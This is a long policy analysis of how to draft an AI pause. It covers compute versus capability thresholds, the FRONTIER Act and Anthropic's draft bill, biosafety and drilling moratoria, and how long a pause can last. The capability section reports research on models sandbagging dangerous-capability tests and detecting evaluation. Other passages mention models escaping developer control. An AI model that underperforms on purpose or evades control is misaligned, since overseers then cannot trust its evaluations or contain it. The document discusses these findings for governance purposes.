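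The delay makes more sense as a security measure, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. The six-week delay is useful if it means that the next model is trained in such an environment from the start.

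Besides the announcement, some evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, written before it listed its shares. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches reasons that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and so accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Requiring developers to register planned training runs in advance would be a better way to verify such delays than relying on securities law.

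### Selling old models while building no new ones

Under the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, companies would use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave idle any they did not need for this. Training frontier models, which takes vast amounts of computing power, would therefore have to stop. Auditors would check how companies used their computing power, which is easier than judging the purpose of a piece of research.

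Some progress would continue. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company could stockpile training data before the pause began. It could also disguise research as customer service, for example by having an outside firm use the model to produce training data and then buying that data. The AI Futures Project proposes a milder scheme that reserves only part of the computing power for customers. Under that scheme, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use. The same promises would suit a full pause.

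Supporters of this approach point out how much existing models can still do. Rodriguez argues that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT exactly as before. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar case for the AI Futures Project's larger plan, a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. It argues that current abilities could support years of growth, given more data centres.

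Yet this pause still allows companies to release new models. A company could finish training a model on Monday, enter the pause on Tuesday and put the model on sale on Wednesday, because the rule requires companies to serve customers. If the new model were good at designing weapons or breaking into power grids, the pause would do nothing to keep it from the public. A release pause would keep it off the market but let the company start training a stronger one.

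| Activity | Release pause | Waiting period | Pretraining delay | All computing power to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a newly finished model | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Using the newest model to build its successor | Continues | Stops for the length of the wait | Continues | Stops |
| Starting a new pretraining run | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Further training of existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
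| Serving models already on the market | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

A government can combine these measures. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes hard caps on the computing power used for research and for single training runs, to guard against sudden dangers such as catastrophic misuse or models that pursue their own aims. For mass unemployment, it proposes a tax on deploying powerful systems, because jobs disappear only when employers use them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would target only the riskiest development and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. Their approach addresses the fear of runaway research but is less useful against a finished model that helps attackers.

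In 2026, Anthropic both delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, Reuters reported.

### Hard cases for the drafter

The main difficulty with a release pause is defining "release". If it means giving a model to anybody outside the company, the pause shuts out independent testers, who are among the people most likely to find the model's flaws. If testers are exempt without limit, a company can call its best customers testers and launch quietly. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 went only to selected partners at first, and an outsider would have struggled to tell whether that was a test or a small launch. An exemption could require each tester to have a stated purpose, cap the number of testers, and forbid the company to charge for access. Defenders who use the model to repair software need a separate exemption, because they want it for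 real work and may need it for months.

A pause should treat downloadable weights more strictly, because the developer cannot get copies back and an exemption for testers could amount to a general release. Testers should use such a model on the developer's machines until the pause ends.

Strict rules for online services can also send people to models that nobody supervises. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models how users move between governed and ungoverned channels when policy changes the relative burden of using each, and it allows for cases where the policy backfires. Whether a release pause backfired would depend on how good the freely downloadable models already were. If they were nearly as good as the withheld ones, determined users would switch to them and the pause would mostly inconvenience everyone else.

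A pause needs a rule for small updates, because companies revise their models often. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei wrote of a hold on new releases. Forbidding every revision would freeze ordinary products, but allowing any minor revision would let a company reach the next generation through a series of small updates. The drafter can avoid this by comparing each update with the model that was on sale when the pause began, rather than with the previous update.

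Fine-tuned versions are harder to write rules for because outsiders make many of them. A hospital may train a model on its own records, and a hobbyist may adapt weights that a company published a year ago. If a rule binds only the original developer, a skilled outsider could still make an old model much more dangerous, but a rule for everyone who fine-tunes would cover thousands of harmless projects. It seems sensible to exempt fine-tuning unless it adds a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard, although someone would have to test for both.

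Security fixes need an exemption from the first day. Developers usually stop misuse with fine-tuning and filters, so a ban on changed versions would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier, which a strict pause on new versions might have kept from users. The AI Futures Project's pause would make fixes even harder, because teaching a model to refuse a newly discovered attack takes training, and the rule leaves no computing power for it. The group partly recognises this problem. It would like to reserve some computing power for safety work during a pause but worries that companies would pass off other research as safety. A small allowance for repairs, reported to the auditor the same day, would have little downside.

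Models already in use are the usual candidates for grandfathering, which means exempting whatever was on the market before the rule began. Businesses have built services on them, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June showed the harm that withdrawal can cause. But a model can become more dangerous without any update. Stelling and colleagues give the example of better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may become harmful when someone connects it to good hacking tools. Grandfathering should therefore exempt a model from the pause but still allow its recall. Amodei's June wording allows for this because it includes the power to reverse a release as well as block one.

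### The gain-of-function pauses

American officials faced the same drafting problem with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. In 2011, two teams alarmed many scientists by making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After a run of laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014, the White House announced a funding pause on 17 October. It covered projects that researchers could "reasonably" expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread, in mammals through the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

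The government withheld new funding and asked researchers with existing grants or private funds to stop voluntarily. Work on natural viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

Although the definition named only three kinds of virus, it covered research meant to protect people. The MERS virus does not make ordinary mice ill, so scientists were adapting it to mice to test drugs and vaccines. The pause applied to this work because it made the virus more harmful in a mammal. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, the pause halted 21 projects, and his agency later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. When nearly half of the cases need an exception, either the definition covered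 work it should not have or officials weakened the rule. The MERS cases suggest that the definition was at fault.

The definition also depended on a forecast. In 2016 the agency decided that a project to make hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded through the American group EcoHealth Alliance, fell outside the pause because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. As a safeguard, it required the researchers to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. In a later experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. When the agency disclosed this result in 2021, it called it unexpected and said the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. AI developers are no better at forecasting what a training run will produce. A pause on models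 "expected" to be dangerous would need a similar safeguard that stops the work on the basis of a measured result, regardless of what anyone had expected.

The agency handled work already under way separately. Menachery, Baric and colleagues (2015) built a hybrid of a bat coronavirus and a mouse-adapted SARS virus. They reported that they had begun the experiments before the pause and that the agency had since reviewed the work and allowed it to continue. For AI, this would mean reviewing a training run that was half finished when a pause began, instead of automatically exempting it or discarding the work.

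The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with case-by-case review. Instead of naming viruses, the new framework covered experiments likely to enhance pathogens that were likely both to spread widely among humans and to cause serious disease. It excluded disease surveillance and vaccine production, which therefore no longer needed individual exceptions. A department panel weighed each project's risks and benefits before funding. Critics complained that the narrower definition let too much through, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years.

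President Trump ordered another pause on 5 May 2025. His order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place, and gave officials 120 days to write one. It covered work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. That summer the National Institutes of Health identified more than 40 projects that might qualify, including some on tuberculosis, a disease very different from the pandemic viruses at issue in 2014. Officials missed the deadline in early September 2025, and researchers whose work the agency had stopped still had no final definition to check it against.

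## Which models to cover: compute, capability and risk

The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research caught drug and vaccine research because officials had to describe dangerous viruses in advance. Drafters of an AI pause have to do the same for dangerous models. They can count the computing power used to train a model (compute), test what the model can do (capability), or ask an official or a judge to decide whether it is too dangerous (risk). Compute is the easiest to measure but the least directly related to the harm people fear. A finding of risk addresses that harm directly but depends on somebody's judgement.

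### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the label should not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results or the number of businesses using it.

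American lawmakers use a training-compute threshold to define which models are covered. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state definitions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same threshold and would also create a power to suspend models. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls outside the American definition, regardless of its capabilities. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes the lower European figure, combined with a test of revenue or research spending.

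In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comments on the group's work, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) defend compute as the best first filter. Compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, developers can usually tell whether they are above the threshold, and the measure is hard to game. Developers also know approximately how much compute a run will use before it begins, so a rule can stop the run before the model exists. An auditor can check the amount afterwards against the number of chips, the hours they ran and the data centre's bills.

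A compute threshold can miss dangerous models because it measures the resources used in training, not a model's capabilities. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its developers still thought the danger serious enough to exclude viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier bill, mentioned models designed for biology, chemistry or hacking, but covered them only above 10²⁶ operations, so a small specialised model would have been exempt.

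### How far a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so the same ability takes less compute each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold improvement in efficiency each year.

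At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. The divisor is about 1.7 after six months and 9 after two years. Efficiency may be improving faster, so the table also shows the result for a sixfold improvement each year.

| Time after lawmakers set the line | Compute needed at 3x a year | Compute needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
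| Six months | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Over six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 12 to 19 per cent, which is small enough for a drafter to ignore. Over six months it falls by about 40 to 60 per cent, which gives a determined company some room to train a stronger model just under the compute threshold. The company would still have to plan and finish a very large training run during the pause, so a fixed threshold is tolerable for six months if an official can add models to the pause by name.

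The drift is too large to ignore in a standing law. At the slower rate, the ability that once required 10²⁶ operations needs only the EU's 10²⁵ after about 25 months, and at the faster rate after about 15. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a model trained at that threshold in 2023 with about a thirtieth of the compute. At the faster rate, it would take about a three-hundredth.

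These figures are rough, partly because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. The compute needed to reach a given level of skill at virology or hacking may fall at a different rate. Some efficient methods also work only in very large training runs, so the compute needed would fall more slowly for developers with modest budgets.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold each year. If that continues for two years, a model at 10²⁶ operations will have used about a twentieth of the compute of the largest one. A pause meant for the frontier would then also stop companies well behind it, while missing models below the threshold that are as capable as frontier models were when lawmakers set it. Arnold and Bernardo call this combination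 of errors "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible".

### Who may move the line

For this reason, Arnold and Bernardo think a way to update it may be the most important part of an AI law. They point out that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, ended up with no way to update its thresholds except to adjust them for inflation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it with at least 180 days' notice. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the official could not lower it. This is odd, because the bill tells the under secretary to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the adjustments should keep the law focused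 on developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But if models below the threshold became dangerous, the under secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law.

A good reason for the restriction is that an agency that can lower a threshold can bring thousands of small developers under a law Congress wrote for a handful of large ones. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that the law could prevent this without fixing the threshold by stating its purpose and confining updates to the most advanced models, or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They also recommend regular reviews, public comment and enough expert staff to carry them out.

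Other laws and proposals give different bodies the job of revising thresholds. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to make them. The 2024 federal bill would have required the commerce secretary to send recommendations to Congress at least every two years. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least annually.

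A pause of a few weeks needs a quick way to add a model that nobody foresaw, but none of these other mechanisms. The FRONTIER Act provides one by letting the commerce secretary amend an emergency order to name another model.

### Longer thinking and borrowed skill

Training compute leaves out inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold without losing performance if they used 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations might therefore match one trained with 10²⁶ for a user willing to pay for the extra inference.

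Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute still ranks models well, because the model with more training does better when both use the same amount of compute to answer. That is true, but a pause has to account for the most that a model below the threshold can do. Cost prevents only some harmful uses. Few criminals could run millions of scams at a hundred times the usual price, but a hostile state looking for one flaw in a power grid's software could easily afford it. The problem is worst with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot limit how long other people's copies run.

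Distillation also weakens a compute threshold, because a developer can copy a model's skill without repeating its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its large reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. The fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach either the European or the American threshold.

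Lawmakers can count more of the compute behind a distilled model, or cover distilled models directly. The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated the data. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, a threshold that would miss cheaper efforts.

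The FRONTIER Act handles distillation better in its emergency orders than in its general definition. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order against one model also covers modified versions of it, including fine-tuned ones, and any model later trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, weights or internal representations. A developer therefore could not evade the order by using the suspended model to teach an older one the same skills. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would not apply to a rival that trained its own model on outputs it had collected independently.

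### Tested capability

A capability threshold applies when a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into well-defended computer systems without help or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability and the classified cyber benchmark under Trump's order of 2 June are both thresholds of this type. They apply however the developer produced the ability, so cheaper training and distillation cannot make them outdated.

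*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. Under its definition, whether a model counts as frontier also depends on the model's tools, permissions and surroundings. This describes the technology well, but a company could not use it to tell whether a pause applied to its next model. A rule would have to name the tests, the passing scores and the tools that testers may use.

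Checking capability is much harder than checking compute. Testers need the finished model, often a version without its safeguards, as well as specialist knowledge and enough time. A capability threshold also cannot stop anyone from training a dangerous model. A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because better scaffolding can raise it later.

Developers have a reason to test their models badly if a high score would delay a product worth billions of dollars. They may allow testers less time, or give the model weaker tools than customers will have. Even without fraud, scores will be too low if testers stop searching when they get a reassuring answer.

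The model itself may also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be prompted to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on arithmetic without asking them to underperform, but let them find a document saying that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 per cent when it had reason to do well, but 34 per cent when a high score would lead to the skill's removal. The situation was artificial and the models are now old, but a threshold that triggers a pause gives a model the same kind of reason to fail.

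Testers can partly counter this by training the model on the task before measuring it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) taught models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the ability. An ability might be harder to recover if the model was trying to hide it, especially if, like OpenAI's Astra, the model could often tell that it was being tested.

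Compute can also help check the results of capability tests. If a company trains a model with five times the compute of its predecessor and the new model does worse at biology, the company should have to explain why. The explanation may be innocent, such as the removal of biology papers from the training data. Arnold and Bernardo also favour combining the two measures, because compute quickly narrows the field and capability tests then show which of the remaining models deserve attention. A drafter could set the compute line low, at 10²⁵ or below, because crossing it would only trigger a test. Small specialised models would still need a separate rule.

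### "Significantly more capable" than what?

Some proposals compare models with one another instead of setting a fixed score. Amodei's waiting period would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's June framework would require a system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for a model "materially more capable" than any covered model the developer has deployed. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such definitions stay current as models improve, without anyone having to amend a number.

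Relative capability thresholds work only if the drafter specifies what a new model is compared with. Suppose that a company a year behind the leaders finishes a model that equals the best one already on sale. The pause would cover the model if it were compared with the company's own products, but not if it were compared with the whole market. The market comparison makes more sense for a pause on releases, since the new model adds little to what criminals can already get. For internal use, the company's own models are the better baseline, because its staff have the least experience of what could go wrong when a new model is much more capable than their previous ones.

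"Significantly" also needs a definition. A model may be far better than its predecessor at hacking and no better at anything else, so an average across many subjects could hide the improvement that matters. Separate comparisons for each danger would catch it, but each added comparison would also raise the chance of triggering the pause by accident, since test scores vary from run to run.

A relative rule also treats any model already released as acceptable, and better measurement cannot fix this. If one company releases a dangerous model the day before the pause, every rival can release an equally dangerous one during it. The rule therefore needs either a fixed limit alongside it or a power to withdraw the model that set the baseline.

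### The FRONTIER Act's finding of risk

A finding of risk depends on a model's safeguards and users as well as the model itself. A model may be acceptable behind a good filter but not if its weights can be downloaded. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model entirely, or only for certain users, uses or channels. An order could also apply only while particular safeguards are missing, and it could cover development and internal use as well as release.

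Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The secretary could act if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be involved in one of three ways:

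- helping to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

An emergency order has two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order lasts up to 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis, with a new finding for each renewal. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the provisional order, and can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic had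 none of these protections when it received the Fable 5 letter in June.

The bill does not specify how likely the harm must be, so a one per cent chance of a thousand deaths may or may not qualify as "material". It is also unclear whether help that a rival's model already offers counts as "publicly available". In June Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could answer that the bill's explicit exclusion for public information applies only to sources other than AI models of this general kind. Anthropic could reply that anyone with a GPT-5.5 subscription had the same help. Congress should add a sentence to settle this, because the answer determines whether other companies may release a dangerous ability once one company has done so.

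Compute also limits this power, because the secretary can suspend only a "frontier model". A model below 10²⁶ operations does not qualify, even if it meets every other condition. The bill would make the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still use any other powers it has, such as export controls, on smaller models. This would have the odd result of giving companies better legal protection for their largest models than for their smaller ones.

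*Congress moves at tech pace* describes how an incident could be serious enough to report but not to justify suspending the model. A developer would have to report a model's escape from its control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. To suspend the model, the secretary would need to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The July breach of Hugging Face would probably have led to a report, but a suspension would have required persuading a hearing officer that the next escape could be far worse.

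### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own bill to members of Congress in the autumn, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes casualty and damage figures in the bill that are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, which match California's. Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly over who makes the decision.

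| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as press reports describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the feared harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Source of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
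| Who suspends the model | Commerce secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court becomes involved | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| Other federal officials | May not act on the same ground | May not suspend a model |

The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), observes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage. That shows how high the threshold is, but both bills cover the risk of such harm, so the government could act before a disaster if it could prove its forecast.

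Hashim (2026) contends in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge before shutting down Fable 5, instead of just sending a letter, and no other agency could have stepped in. The FRONTIER Act would also close off other ways to stop a model, but it would give the secretary a fast one.

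Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he offers the best defence of it, which thezvi quotes at length in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that the power to shut down models is among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit it. Anthropic has obvious reasons to worry about this after its year with the Trump administration. It also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down, and an outsider can't tell from the draft which concern weighed more.

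The draft looks weak on the evidence a judge would need. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Thezvi) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that an independent evaluator's assessment should support each request to block a model. But evaluators would only have to register with Commerce, and the companies they examine could pay them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, and Commerce could revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods failed.

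Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Its June framework handles suspension better than the draft's reported terms do. It suggests that remedies for imminent dangers be provisional and lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. The Commerce Department could then act the same evening, but it would need a court's approval to keep a model offline beyond that period.

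These powers are of little use if the developer cannot shut its model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

### Five hundred feet of water

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, American officials learned how a weak proxy can defeat a pause. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The well lay under about 5,000 feet of water. At the end of May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deep-water drilling, which his department defined as drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work on 33 wells.

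Water depth is somewhat related to the danger of drilling, much as training compute is to the danger of a model. Rigs that stand on the seabed generally work in water up to about 400 or 500 feet deep. In deeper water, companies use floating rigs, often with the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, on the seabed, where repairs are difficult. But the department's safety report did not justify its 500-foot line this way. It discussed the difficulties of drilling at depths beyond 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500 feet.

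Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplies ships to the industry, sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium because he found it probably "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal standard for an agency decision without adequate reasons. He criticised the department for not explaining the 500-foot line and for concluding from one rig's failure that all the others were dangerous. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling.

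Four days later Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another, to last until 30 November. The new order covered floating rigs and others that used blowout preventers on the seabed, with no minimum depth. It came with a longer explanation of why this equipment and the industry's capacity to contain a spill were concerning. Critics complained, largely correctly, that it stopped nearly the same rigs as before. But the department could now connect the rule to something that had gone wrong, and no court had blocked the second order by the time Salazar lifted it.

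If an agency chose a compute threshold and based an AI pause on it alone, the pause could be challenged on the same grounds. Congress has more freedom, because courts do not require it to justify each number in a statute. An agency order under the FRONTIER Act would face the same "arbitrary and capricious" standard that Feldman applied. The secretary would have to explain what a model could do and why its safeguards were inadequate, as its size alone would not justify the order.

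The change of proxy also gave companies something they could fix. An oil company can test a blowout preventer but cannot change the depth of the water, just as an AI developer can add a safeguard to a finished model but cannot undo the computation that went into it. Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, about seven weeks early, for operators that met new safety rules and whose chief executives certified that they had complied. Companies still had to show that they could contain a blowout in deep water before drilling resumed, and the department did not approve the first permit for a well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011.

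## How long a pause can last

An AI pause has to last long enough to finish the work it is for, but end before developers outside it catch up. If the work would take longer than that, the drafter has to reduce the work, slow the outside developers or persuade them to join. Ken Salazar did not face this problem when he halted deep-water drilling for six months, because he did not have to worry that a foreign company would drill the same wells first.

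### How long the work takes

Testing and repairs have taken weeks. The order of 2 June allows up to 30 days for a government review. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within the 18 days of the Fable 5 halt, and OpenAI's September repairs took 11 days. These figures are probably low, because the companies were losing money or research time and wanted to finish. OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not prevent another escape a month later.

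Securing a whole company takes longer. Anthropic allowed at least six weeks to protect its next model's weights and improve the model's alignment, and UA.News reports that the company is also gradually replacing outside software components with its own. Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back for about four months. Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that this delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

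Governments can write voluntary rules fairly quickly. The Trump administration finished its framework for reviewing models in about two months. Binding rules take much longer. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months before officials had a replacement policy, and in 2025 they missed a 120-day deadline for another. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. A pause of a few months is therefore far too short to write a new law, but it might be long enough for an agency to set technical standards under an existing one.

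The longest estimates are for making very advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Past repairs offer little help in choosing between these views, because nobody has yet had to align a system more capable than its makers.

### How far behind the followers are

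An American pause can last no longer than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. Estimates of that lead range from four months to more than a year, largely because people measure different things.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate gives a rough upper limit on how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months, but thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because they would have less to copy.

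The seven-month average that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI probably understates the American lead, because it uses public release dates and Chinese companies tend to release finished models sooner than American ones do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, bases its estimate on computing power instead. It calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which at past rates of progress should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then subtracts about six and a half months for distillation, leaving an estimate close to Epoch's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from 2025, assumes a tenfold advantage in computing power and estimates that this gives a lead of one to two years.

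Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the frontier by about four months, counting models from every country. This is the most relevant figure for a pause meant to prevent misuse, because criminals no longer need the withheld model once they can download one with the same capabilities. A company that withholds a dangerous hacking model for a year might protect the public for only part of that time.

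These are all averages across many abilities, and the lag may be shorter in the abilities that matter most. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software largely by itself. That skill is useful for hacking and for building the next model.

### Why a pause slows the followers too

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They train their models on the outputs of leading ones, a practice called distillation, and a single campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. They also adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, and buy specialised training data for far less a few months after its first buyers. If the leading developers pause, these advantages will eventually run out.

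The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind and would take 12 months to catch up, which implies that they would slow to between a third and two-thirds of their usual speed.

Companies behind the leading developers would probably not slow down straight away. A company that is six months behind when the pause starts can keep learning from the better models already on sale until it nearly matches them. Developers can make this copying harder. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But customers can still see the code a model writes and most of the actions it takes, so coding skill is hard to protect this way.

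A drafter should not count the benefit of reduced copying twice. If new defences stop most copying, the American lead should grow, but a pause would then slow the followers less because they would already be copying less.

### A five-month pause against three leads

If American companies stop improving their models for five months while they secure their weights and test their newest systems, and Chinese companies carry on, the American lead shrinks by five months multiplied by the Chinese companies' speed as a share of their usual speed. The table uses full speed and half speed, the middle of the range implied by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

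| Lead at the start | Lead left if followers keep their usual speed | Lead left if followers slow to half speed | Longest pause at usual speed that leaves a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None: followers are a month ahead | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 9.5 months | 11 months |

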